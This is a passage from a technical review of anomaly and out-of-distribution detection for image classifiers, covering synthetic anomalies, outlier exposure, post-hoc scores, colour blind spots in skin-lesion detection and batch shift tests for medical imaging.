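| Augmentation predictor | Cutout | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
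| Augmentation predictor | Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Augmentation predictor | Inversion | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |

Every detector did best on each kind of controlled anomaly when it had trained on the same alteration. The augmentation predictor trained on cutouts scored close to 50% on everything else, a near-complete blind spot. It had learned to detect black patches, and an upside-down picture has none, so the network has little to distinguish it from a normal picture.

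Training with an alteration that poorly matches the anomalies can be worse than training with none. When the anomalies were cutouts, three local alterations (cutout and two forms of CutPaste) improved on the ordinary autoencoder, and nine of the other ten made detection significantly worse. But when the anomalies were flips or inverted colours, none of the 13 alterations significantly harmed the denoising autoencoder.

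The size of the alteration also matters, and the right kind of alteration at the wrong size can produce a worse detector than training on normal data alone. The patches in the cutout anomalies were on average 19% as wide as the picture. Training on patches up to 40% as wide as the picture gave better results than the ordinary autoencoder, and training on patches 60% as wide or more gave worse results.

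Real anomalies sometimes closely match an alteration used in training. When house-number 6s were normal and 9s were anomalies, the ordinary autoencoder reached an AUROC of only 54.9% because it rebuilt both digits well. The denoising autoencoder trained on rotations reached 90.3%. A 9 looks like an upside-down 6, so this network turned it into a 6, and its output differed greatly from the input.

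### Better on average, worse on cars

Training on synthetic anomalies can raise a detector's average AUROC while creating a blind spot that the plain detector didn't have. Yoo and colleagues used CIFAR-10 aeroplanes as the normal class and trained DeepSAD with rotated aeroplanes as synthetic anomalies. Its average AUROC over the other nine classes was higher than that of Deep SVDD, the plain detector. DeepSAD was better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily.

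They attribute this to the backgrounds. Cars and trucks stand on the ground, which makes them easy to tell from aeroplanes in the sky. A rotated aeroplane still has sky around it, so training on rotations teaches the detector to separate aeroplanes from other things in the sky, such as birds, and to rely less on the ground. The denoising autoencoder showed the same pattern more weakly. Choosing a detector by its average score alone would favour the one trained on rotations, even though it had become worse at detecting trucks.

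Real anomalies can distort a detector in the same way when the training examples cover only some kinds. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on labelled anomalies of one kind. In recordings used to detect misuse of mobile-phone frequencies, training on one kind of misuse raised the detection rate for that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93% at a fixed false alarm rate. The detection rate for two other kinds fell by more than 50%.

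The damage depended on how closely the training anomalies resembled normal data. In a test on pictures of clothing with tops as the normal class, training on shirts, which look like tops, improved detection of pullovers but left boots and other dissimilar items no easier to detect, and sometimes much harder. Training on sneakers raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and left the rest about the same. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies resembling normal data change the detector's score more, and so disrupt detection of other anomalies.

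Subtle alterations are the natural choice for synthetic anomalies meant to catch subtle defects, but on this evidence they are also the most likely to worsen detection of other kinds of anomalies.

### Factory defects and new classes

Detecting small defects and detecting unfamiliar objects call for different alterations to the training images. Li and colleagues, who devised CutPaste, compared it with a network that predicts rotation. On factory defects, the basic version of CutPaste reached an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 73.1% for rotation. On one-class CIFAR-10, rotation did better, reaching 91.3%, compared with 69.4% for CutPaste and 60.2% for cutout.

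The matching rule explains CutPaste's success with defects less easily than it explains the controlled tests. CutPaste's pasted rectangles resemble real scratches only in that both break a regular pattern in one small place. The distance score may also help, because it replaces the classifier's output. In the two-feature example, a distance computed from both features would catch the input with x₂ = 10 that the classifier missed.

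This looser kind of resemblance is hard to measure in advance. Yoo and colleagues tried a standard measure of the difference between two sets of features, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Averaged over four datasets, rotated normal pictures were closer to the real anomalies than unaltered ones were (1.04 against 1.23). On CIFAR-10 they were no closer (0.267 against 0.265), yet rotation helped more there than any other alteration. The measure also requires examples of the real anomalies. The matching rule is therefore well supported where the experimenters made the anomalies themselves, but with real anomalies it mostly explains results after the fact.

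### Compounded corruptions

Some synthetic anomalies reach well beyond what they resemble. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, make them in two steps. The first replaces a random rectangle of one training picture with the same region of a picture from another class. The second damages the result with a random corruption, such as noise, snow, fog, blur or JPEG compression, at one of five strengths. For a classifier with K classes, these pictures become class K + 1, and the loss is

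E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + E[ℓ(f(x̃), K + 1)],

where ℓ is cross-entropy and x̃ is a synthetic anomaly. The probability of the extra class serves as the OOD score.

Mixed images fill the space between classes, and corrupted images surround each class with nearby anomalies. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and house numbers as the unfamiliar input, training on mixed images alone gave an AUROC of 72.2%, training on corrupted images alone gave 99.5%, and training on both gave 99.7%.

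Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 detector on the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. It reached an AUROC of 91.6% and an FPR95 of 40%, compared with 80.1% and 75.6% for classifier confidence. The test mixes covariate and semantic shift because the ImageNet-R classes differ from the CIFAR-100 classes, although the paper presents the result as detecting a change of style.

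A cleaner test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven subjects. With photographs as the normal data, the detector's AUROC was 96.0% on paintings but only 64.5% on cartoons and 57.8% on sketches. Generalised ODIN, which splits the classifier's output into two factors and needs no anomalies for training, reached 88.0% on paintings, 95.0% on cartoons and 99.9% on sketches. The detector probably did poorly on sketches because it was trained on pasted rectangles, noise and fog, none of which appear in a clean line drawing. Detectors trained on sketches flagged the other three styles almost perfectly, so the blind spot depended on the normal data.

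This method may also flag too many images. When the pasted rectangle is tiny, the synthetic anomaly is almost an ordinary foggy or noisy photograph, but the detector is still trained to treat it as abnormal. A team that wants its detector to ignore light fog should check whether it now rejects foggy images that the task model gets right.

### Real pictures from outside

Outlier exposure trains the detector on real images from another source instead of altered ones. It lowers accuracy under covariate shift, and the detector tends to miss anomalies that differ from those images.

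Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put this into a formula. With high probability, the error of the trained network on normal and real OOD inputs is at most

(lowest possible error on normal and outside data) + α·L·W + (terms that shrink with more data).

Here α is the weight of the outlier loss, L limits how fast that loss can change from one input to another, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance the outlier images used in training would have to move to match those met in use. Collecting more training outliers of the same kind shrinks the last terms but does not change W. The formula gives only an upper bound, so a large W makes failure possible but not certain.

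Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by searching among the network's features for the worst cases within a fixed distance of the outside data, then training on them. The method cut average FPR95 by 2 to 13 points on the CIFAR benchmarks, but it protects only against anomalies within that distance.

Published results for outlier exposure may overstate how well it would work in a new system. Yoo and colleagues note that researchers have chosen outside images to suit the test, using a collection that contains CIFAR-10 for tests on CIFAR-10 and a larger version of ImageNet for tests on ImageNet. A team building a detector for an unusual camera has no such collection. Real images also aren't always better for training than synthetic ones. In one comparison on CIFAR-100 by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, outlier exposure averaged an AUROC of 86.0%, while compounded corruptions, a synthetic method,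 averaged 99.5%.

### When the real anomalies are unknown

The "flag" list is a sensible first source of synthetic anomalies. To help catch anomalies that nobody has listed, a team can tune the alteration on unlabelled data, mix several kinds of alteration, or run a plain detector alongside.

*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023, revised 2025) introduced the tuning approach, called ST-SSAD. It uses a batch of unlabelled data that contains some anomalies, and training alternates between two steps. The first teaches the detector to separate normal pictures from synthetic anomalies. The second adjusts the alteration that makes the synthetic anomalies, for example the size and shape of a dark patch, to reduce the average distance from the unlabelled examples to the centres of the normal and synthetic groups. The method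 rescales the features first so that it can't reduce the distance by shrinking everything. An earlier method by the same group had to train a separate detector for every candidate setting before comparing them.

ST-SSAD had the highest AUROC on 9 of 23 kinds of factory defect, more than any competitor in the main comparison. On 18 tasks with house-number digits, it was significantly better overall than every baseline. Its results varied widely between defects, as these examples show (AUROC in per cent).

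| Defect | ST-SSAD | Deep SVDD | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing cable | 99.8 | 46.6 | 92.0 |
| Grey stroke on tile | 97.4 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Thread on metal grid | 97.3 | 20.9 | 58.3 |
| Oil on tile | 55.4 | 69.0 | 41.4 |
| Thread on carpet | 48.3 | 74.2 | 39.4 |
| Metal on carpet | 7.6 | 73.9 | 5.6 |

Tuning can't go beyond what the alteration can produce. The patches in ST-SSAD always darken the picture, but oil stains on the tiles are brighter than their surroundings. No setting of a rounded patch looks like a long, thin thread. On carpets contaminated with metal, the detector ranked most defective pieces as more normal than clean ones. The method also learns only from anomalies in the unlabelled batch, so tuning doesn't account for faults that first occur later.

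Training on several kinds of synthetic anomaly covers a wider range of anomalies, but more diversity doesn't always improve detection. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues measured the diversity of synthetic anomalies by how far apart they lie in a classifier's outputs, and recommend high diversity. In their comparison, however, corrupted blends of two whole pictures had a diversity of 3.3 and gave an AUROC of 92.5%, while uncorrupted pictures with a pasted rectangle had a diversity of 2.27 and gave 98.6%. Mixing can also make some anomalies harder to detect. When Ye and colleagues trained on both shirts and trainers, most kinds of clothing became easier to detect, but trousers became harder at all three mixing ratios they tried.

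When training mixes several alterations, it probably matters whether each picture gets one of them or all of them. Yoo and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder after rotating, flipping and shifting every picture. It detected flipped pictures with an AUROC of 72.6%, compared with 86.5% after training on flips alone. Drawing one alteration at random for each training picture keeps each kind recognisable.

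The third option is to keep a plain detector, trained only on normal data, alongside the one trained on synthetic anomalies. The aeroplane experiment and the carpet defects both suggest that the plain detector can catch anomalies that the other no longer detects. The system can flag an input when either score passes its threshold, as long as both thresholds are made stricter to limit false alarms.

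Suppose a detector trained on synthetic anomalies and a plain detector produce independent scores, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal inputs. One kind of anomaly raises only the trained detector's score, by 3 units, and another raises only the plain detector's score by the same amount. At a 5% false alarm rate, the trained detector alone catches 91% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Using both detectors at a 2.5% false alarm rate each, and flagging any input that either one flags, catches about 85% of both kinds with a combined false alarm rate just under 5%. The combined rate can't exceed 5% even if the scores are not independent.

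The choice of plain detector matters, because the autoencoder in the table failed on metal in carpets, as ST-SSAD did, but Deep SVDD did not. The plain detector also needs its own encoder, so that the two detectors don't share blind spots.

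## Choosing what the detector reads from the network

Many teams inherit a task model that somebody else trained with augmentation, and retraining it may cost too much. They can still choose what the detector reads: the model's outputs, its final features, the features of an earlier layer, or the features of a separate encoder. Each keeps different information about the input, so the choice affects which shifts the detector can pick up.

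### Scores designed for plain training

Researchers have developed many post-hoc scores on one network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the standard recipe, and some scores rely on properties of that network. For example, ReAct relies on how the final features of such a network respond to different images. Normal images produce fairly even values, while unfamiliar images produce lower values with a few spikes. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed level and computes the energy score from the result.

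In a simplified network, confidence is the sum of four final features. A normal picture gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and an unfamiliar one gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3), so the sums are 4 and 3.6. A cap of 1.2 on each feature leaves the normal picture at 4 and lowers the unfamiliar one to 1.8, which makes them much easier to tell apart. Another training recipe might teach the network to leave most features at zero, so that a normal picture gives (0, 0, 0, 2.5) and an unfamiliar one gives (0, 0, 1, 1.2). The same cap then lowers the normal picture from 2.5 to 1.2 and leaves the unfamiliar one at 2.2, so the detector rates the unfamiliar picture as more normal.

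Krumpl and colleagues found a similar reversal among their 56 ImageNet models. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures with blended labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels to match. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with stronger augmentation and softened labels. The last two columns of the table show FPR95 for unfamiliar pictures from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

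| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC, 21 scores and 8 test sets | FPR95, largest raw output | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | about 89% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Each recipe made the classifier more accurate and the detectors worse. ReAct beat the detector that uses the largest raw output on the first three models but did worse on the last. From the standard recipe to TorchVision 2, the features varied less and the feature vectors became shorter. With TorchVision 2, the share of features close to zero grew more than a hundredfold.

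MixUp's blended labels probably explain part of the damage it does to detection. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the raw output for the correct class rises further above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. But for a blend labeled 70% dog and 30% cat, the loss is smallest when the two raw outputs differ by only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A network trained on many such blends learns to produce modest outputs for every picture, so its outputs for normal and unfamiliar pictures differ less.

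Scores that don't depend on large outputs or on a particular pattern of spikes, such as nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM, held up better. GRAM reads many layers. At each one, it arranges the responses as a matrix F, with one row per feature channel and one column per position in the image, and computes G = F Fᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of channels responds together. For each class, it stores the lowest and highest value of every entry of G over the training images, then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside those ranges. fDBD measures how far the final features lie from the borders between the predicted class and the others, relative to their distance from the average training features.

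GRAM lost an average of 1.7 points of AUROC across the recipes compared with the standard model, and fDBD lost 2.2. SCALE, which rescales the final features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank among the 21 scores (5.2, against 6.5 for GRAM), but its results varied much more from model to model. A team that knows its task model had plain training can reasonably use SCALE. If the model was heavily augmented or its training history wasn't recorded, GRAM, fDBD or nearest neighbours are safer. The scores divided the same way on four vision transformers, a newer network design.

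### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of test data explained 34%, the training recipe alone 10%, the choice of score alone 7%, and the pairing of recipe and score 21%. Without the test sets closest to ImageNet, on which every score performs poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

Supervised contrastive training, which pulls together images of the same class, shows why the training method and the detector's score should be chosen together. It greatly improved the nearest-neighbour detector that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet comparison, the model trained this way averaged an AUROC of 79.0% over the 21 scores, ten points below the standard model. The two studies differ in dataset and averaging, but a team that read only one would reach the wrong conclusion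 about the detectors in the other.

The link between accuracy and detection is also less general than it appears. Among models no more accurate than the standard model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.38, but most of these models had adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to fool the network. This correlation therefore mainly reflects the effect of adversarial training strong enough to damage a classifier.

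Not every augmentation harms detection. PixMix, which mixes training pictures with fractals and similar images, improved anomaly detection in its original paper, and some augmentations also helped in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues' results on ImageNet only partly support this. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one picture without mixing labels, reached an average AUROC of 89.7%, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of alterations, reached 89.5%, both slightly above the standard model. The two PixMix models were slightly below it, at 88.1% and 87.3%. Differences of a point are small beside the 5 to 15 points that models trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 lose, so the kind of augmentation matters more than whether a recipe uses any.

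This comparison doesn't measure the blind spots that augmentation is expected to create. The eight test sets contain new classes, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and artificial patterns, some of which imitate sensor failures. They don't contain ImageNet objects with the brightness, colours or sharpness altered as in training. A detector that uses a high-ranking score may still accept every photograph from a camera with the wrong exposure.

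### New classes or wrong answers

The choice of score also depends on whether the detector should flag unfamiliar inputs or the task model's mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues tested each score on both, and on separating unfamiliar pictures from normal ones that the classifier got wrong. The table gives the AUROC for three scores.

| Score | Wrong against right answers, normal pictures | Unfamiliar against correctly classified | Unfamiliar against misclassified |
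|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The largest class probability often mistakes a difficult normal picture for an unfamiliar one. This helps a team that follows Averly and Chao and wants to flag whatever the model gets wrong, but it hinders a team looking for new diseases or broken instruments, because hard but ordinary cases crowd out the ones it wants to find. GRAM detects unfamiliar pictures equally well in both columns, but it does not show which normal pictures the classifier gets wrong. Since no single score in the table does both jobs well, a team that needs both should set separate thresholds on two scores.

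### Marks that look like the lesion

A detector can overlook an unusual mark because of its colour. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using about 25,000 photographs without rulers, ink or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink annotations or colour charts. Most detectors worked better when the marks were close to the reddish brown of the average lesion than when they were green, purple or black. They call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

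The table gives AUROC for five of the scores on a small network, ResNet-18. Like-coloured charts are red, orange or yellow, and unlike-coloured ones are green, blue, black or grey. DICE computes its confidence from only the most important connections into the output layer.

| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink | Like-coloured charts | Unlike-coloured charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7% | 70.1% | 91.3% | 90.6% |
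| Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 63.6% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| GRAM | 80.3% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Largest class probability | 69.8% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 55.4% |
| DICE | 69.0% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 57.0% |

Averaged over ink and charts, scores computed from hidden features lost 7.1 points on marks of a dissimilar colour, while scores computed from the outputs or final features lost 1.5. The output scores were not better detectors despite their smaller loss, because they barely detected the colour charts, on which Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances reached AUROCs above 0.9.

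The missed marks also matter clinically because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. A failure-based detector should therefore flag these photographs as well.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how distance scores treat variance. Normal skin photographs differ a lot in colour, so the feature directions that carry colour have high variance. Mahalanobis distance divides by that variance, so a mark of a very different colour moves the features a long way along those directions but adds little to the score. They found that the directions that best separated red ink from other ink tended to have higher variance (rank correlation 0.47). The explanation is incomplete, because the nearest-neighbour score doesn't divide by variance, yet its gap between ink colours was larger than that of Mahalanobis distance,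 at 15.6 points.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives better evidence that the task itself matters. Researchers trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright in an X-ray, and pasted small squares of varying brightness into test images. Mahalanobis AUROC was 6.3% lower on average for dark squares than for bright ones. They then darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new networks, and the detector did worse on bright squares, by 4.3%. Only the brightness of the heart had changed, so a detector's sensitivity to a mark depends partly on which features the task model has learned to use.

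The effect looks real, but its size is less certain, and it may be small for many kinds of mark. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 with purple and 839 with black. With so few, the standard error of an AUROC of 77% is about 6 points, and repeating the training 25 times doesn't reduce it. The colour charts are far more numerous, and their Mahalanobis gap was 1.3 points, or 2.3 points when the researchers recoloured the charts digitally to rule out other differences between the photographs. In a test on metal nuts, the two ink colours were almost equally far from the colour of the metal, so the gap in results between them is weak evidence about the effect of similarity.

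### Colour jitter and coloured ink

Anthony and colleagues also tried colour jitter as a remedy. They had trained their main networks without colour augmentation, and they trained others with jitter that varied brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 20% (light) or 80% (heavy). The table gives the AUROC on ink after light jitter, with the change from the networks without jitter in brackets.

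| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 90.1% (+4.5) | 77.3% (+7.2) |
| Mahalanobis | 85.6% (+8.6) | 70.9% (+7.3) |
| GRAM | 67.3% (−13.1) | 59.2% (−13.5) |
| Largest class probability | 63.5% (−6.3) | 71.8% (+3.1) |
| DICE | 61.8% (−7.2) | 71.6% (+0.3) |

Training a network to ignore colour made two distance scores better at finding coloured ink. This need not contradict the idea that augmentation creates blind spots, because jitter changes colours across the whole photograph, whereas ink changes a small part of it and adds an unfamiliar shape. A network that ignores overall colour can still react to the shape, and may react more clearly because normal photographs now differ less from one another.

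A simplified detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it reads two features, the photograph's overall colour, which has a standard deviation of 3, and the presence of line-like marks, which has a standard deviation of 1. It scores each photograph by the plain squared distance from the average of both. About 5% of normal photographs are more than 5.9 units from the average colour, so they score above 34.6 on colour alone, and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal photographs must be at least that high. The detector therefore accepts an inked photograph of average colour that is 4 units from the average on marks, because it scores only 16. If training removes colour from the features, the threshold drops to 3.84 and the detector flags the same photograph, but it would then miss a photograph tinted entirely green. Anthony and colleagues didn't test whole-image tints, so their results don't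 show whether jitter created this blind spot, the one it would be most likely to create.

Heavy jitter lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 0.1 for light jitter. It also lowered the DICE score by 11 points on red ink, but raised the Mahalanobis score by 11.5 points on the other colours. GRAM lost 11 to 14 points under both light and heavy jitter, on red ink and on the other colours, although it was among the most stable scores in the ImageNet comparison. GRAM's stability across general training recipes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain stable under a particular augmentation on a particular kind of image.

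A second remedy edits the network's features without changing the network. The researchers found the five feature directions that best separated like-coloured marks from unlike-coloured ones, collected them as the columns of a matrix U, and replaced each feature vector F with (I − UUᵀ)F, which sets its component along those directions to zero. They chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. The gap between ink colours shrank for several distance scores but not all. The edit requires example marks from both colour groups, and the resulting score cannot detect any change that moves the features only along the five directions. It suits a detector that looks for ink and charts, but a team that also needs to detect a colour cast from a faulty camera should keep the original features for that purpose.

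### Picking a layer

Early layers usually keep more of the information that augmentation teaches a network to ignore, so they are a good place to look for changes in camera or lighting. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that this is one reason GRAM performs steadily on very simple unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits, whose distinguishing information may have faded by the final layer.

A team can't assume that an early layer will work. When Anthony and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance at each layer of their ResNet-18, the AUROC varied widely. Red ink was easier to detect than purple or black ink at most layers, but not at all of them. Anthony and Kamnitsas had earlier found that the best layer for detecting one kind of mark can be the worst for another.

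For each kind of mark, Anthony and colleagues reported the best of all the settings they tried, judged by performance on those same marks. For Mahalanobis, that meant the best of 66 places in the network. This is a fair way to show what a score could achieve, but a team that doesn't know which marks will turn up can't choose a layer this way and should expect lower figures.

Combining layers reduces the risk. A version that merges the Mahalanobis scores of several layers had only four settings to choose from and did about as well as the best single layer. Its AUROC was 63.7% on unlike-coloured ink and 95.5% on unlike-coloured charts. A team that must use a single layer can choose it by testing a few marks and lighting changes from its "flag" list, as long as it saves other examples for the final test.

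### Reading a separate encoder

The task model's outputs are poorly suited to detecting changes that it was trained to ignore. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares outputs with features as detector inputs on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Its detectors test whether a batch of images, rather than a single image, comes from the same distribution as a reference set.

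The output test takes the task model's probability for each class and compares its distribution in the batch with its distribution in the reference set, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The feature test compares the encoder's features instead, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(z, z̃)] + E[k(z′, z̃′)] − 2E[k(z, z′)].

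Here z and z̃ are the features of two images from the reference set, z′ and z̃′ are the features of two images from the batch, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two feature vectors move apart. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the average similarity within each set equals the average similarity between them, and the expression is zero. The test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recomputes the expression each time to decide whether the measured value is larger than chance would produce.

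In one experiment, the task model graded breast density in mammograms, and the researchers changed the mix of scanners in batches of 250 examinations with four images each. The output test detected 25% of these changes, while the feature test detected at least 80% with every trained encoder, including the task model's own. The features therefore kept scanner information that the final layer discarded. In chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among the patients.

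The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle changes. When the share of women in one X-ray collection fell from 44% to 25%, neither the task model's encoder nor one trained to classify ImageNet photographs detected the change, even with large batches. Encoders trained without labels detected 85% of such changes with 250 images and 100% with 1,000. Among these, the one trained on ImageNet sometimes beat those trained on medical images, so a team may be able to use an existing encoder instead of training its own.

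When the proportion of sick patients changed, the output test was clearly better than the feature tests, which missed more than half of the changes on average. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of test together. Four density grades meant four output tests plus one feature test, and each of the five tests used a 1% significance level to keep the overall false alarm rate near 5%. With batches of 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of change.

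Together, the two tests also help identify the cause of a detected shift. The method uses the task model's outputs to estimate how common each diagnosis is in the batch, then resamples the reference set to match. If the features no longer differ, a change in how common the diseases are explains the shift. If they still differ, something about the images has changed, and the outputs show whether the mix of diagnoses has also changed. With 500 images (250 examinations for mammograms), the method correctly identified an average of 89% of changes of scanner or imaging site.

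These encoders can't necessarily recognise a single image from a new scanner. Suppose the scanner shifts one feature by 0.3 standard deviations. Using that feature to detect single images gives an AUROC of about 58%, little better than guessing. The average over a batch of 250 independent images varies much less. When it is compared with the average of 1,000 reference images, the same shift is more than four standard errors, which a test will almost always detect. Batches can make a weak signal usable, but they can't recover a signal that an exactly invariant encoder has removed.

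The encoders trained without labels used SimCLR, but the paper doesn't list the augmentations, so the result can't show how much an aligned augmentation hides a change of scanner. Even if training used SimCLR's usual crops, colour distortion and blur, two things would have helped the detector. It read the encoder's features, which keep more information than the projection head's output, and a change of scanner affects more than brightness and contrast. A team using a SimCLR encoder for out-of-distribution detection should check its augmentations against the changes it expects.

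### Keeping distances from collapsing

Another approach constrains the network so that it can't merge different inputs in the first place. Researchers use the term "feature collapse" when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as normal ones. A remedy is to require that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the requirement, known as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, as

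K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂, where d is a distance, measured between inputs on the outside and between features in the middle, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit keeps the features from jumping when the input changes slightly. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. It rules out exact invariance, because if an altered photograph T(x) had the same features as x, the middle term would be zero while the left side was positive.

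Networks with residual connections can meet the constraint. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1, then by the triangle inequality, the block's outputs for two inputs are between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times as far apart as the inputs. Engineers limit α with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector.

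The guarantee weakens as blocks are added. With α = 0.5 and the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1/65,000. Distances could shrink that much without breaking the constraint, so its effect in a deep network has to be measured.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with spectral normalisation, fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, and flagged inputs where the combined density was low. They compared this with an ordinary classifier scored by the entropy of its probabilities, two earlier distance-preserving methods (DUQ and SNGP), and an ensemble of five classifiers. The table gives AUROC for unfamiliar images from three sources.

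| Method | Distance constraint | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | None | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | Penalty on gradients | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Density on features | Spectral normalisation | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Five-network ensemble | None | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

With a single network, the density method matched the ensemble, and it classified as accurately as the ordinary classifier (96.0%). In another test, handwritten digits were the normal data and pictures of clothing were the unfamiliar data. The constrained network separated the two, while two older designs without residual connections gave them overlapping densities.

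These results don't show that the constraint is responsible. The density method differs from the ordinary classifier in both its score and its training, and the digit test compares different network designs. Preserving distances is evidently not enough on its own, since DUQ, which also preserves them, did worse than the ordinary classifier on all three sources, and SNGP did worse on one. When the normal data were CIFAR-100, SNGP's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 78.9%, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary classifier.

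The larger objection is that the constraint preserves distance between inputs, which is usually measured pixel by pixel and is a poor guide to what matters. In a photograph 200 pixels square, with brightness values from 0 to 255, raising every pixel by 10 moves it by √(40,000 × 10²) = 2,000 units. Darkening a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 100, enough to add a small dark spot to a mole, moves it by √(100 × 100²) = 1,000 units. The constraint would allow the network to treat the harmless change as twice as large as the one that could alter the diagnosis.

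Distance preservation also conflicts with aligned augmentation, because two altered copies of a photograph can be far apart in pixels. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on very large datasets might also produce well-behaved features, but it would do so only for differences that the augmentations don't alter. Distance preservation therefore suits teams that can avoid strong augmentation better than those that need it for the task model. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested detection on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but their main results average over all corruption types, so a team that wants protection against changes in brightness or colour would have to test for them separately.

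### When a second detector helps

Running two detectors side by side covers a blind spot only if their invariances differ. Suppose each detector accepts 95% of normal photographs and ignores brightness completely, so it flags 5% of dark photographs, the same as its false alarm rate. Together, the two miss about 90% of dark photographs if their errors are independent (0.95 × 0.95), 95% if their errors coincide, and 90% even if they never flag the same photograph.

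The pair flags more dark photographs than one detector would, but it also flags more normal ones, so it still flags both kinds equally often. Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't change this. Five independent ones would flag 23% of the dark photographs and 23% of the normal ones, the same result as flagging photographs at random.

Replacing one of the two with a detector that flags 80% of dark photographs reduces the share the pair misses to 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%, if the errors are independent. Almost all of the improvement comes from the new detector. The other is useful for catching something else, such as an unfamiliar disease.

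Two scores that read the same final features will usually share the blind spots of the encoder, however different their formulas look. Two networks trained from different starting points with the same augmentation list are likely to share them as well. Differences in what a detector reads are more useful than differences in how it calculates. For the skin classifier of Roy and colleagues, a team might pair its readings like this:

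| Shift to flag | Reading likely to miss it | Reading to add |
|---|---|---|
| Very dark or overexposed photograph | Final features of the classifier | Average brightness of the raw image |
| Strong colour cast | Final features of the classifier | Colour of a white card in the picture |
| Severe blur | Final features of the classifier | Contrast between neighbouring pixels in the raw image |
| Ink or a colour chart | Class probabilities | Distance among features from several layers |
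| Unfamiliar disease | Brightness and sharpness of the raw image | Distance among the classifier's features |

Measurements of the raw image take little compute, and augmentation can't affect them because they involve no training. They catch only the faults that someone thought to measure, and some need careful thresholds, since dark skin also lowers the average brightness of a photograph. A separate encoder catches a wider range of faults but requires running a second network on every photograph. It also has its own invariances, which users have to look up or measure before relying on it to catch what the task model's features miss.

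## Testing a detector for its blind spots

The list of augmentations used in training helps predict where a detector may be blind, but its blind spots also depend on the score, the layer and the training method, so they have to be measured. The builder can measure them, as can an outside assessor who has the whole system and a labelled set of normal inputs not used in training.

### Sweeping the strength of each alteration

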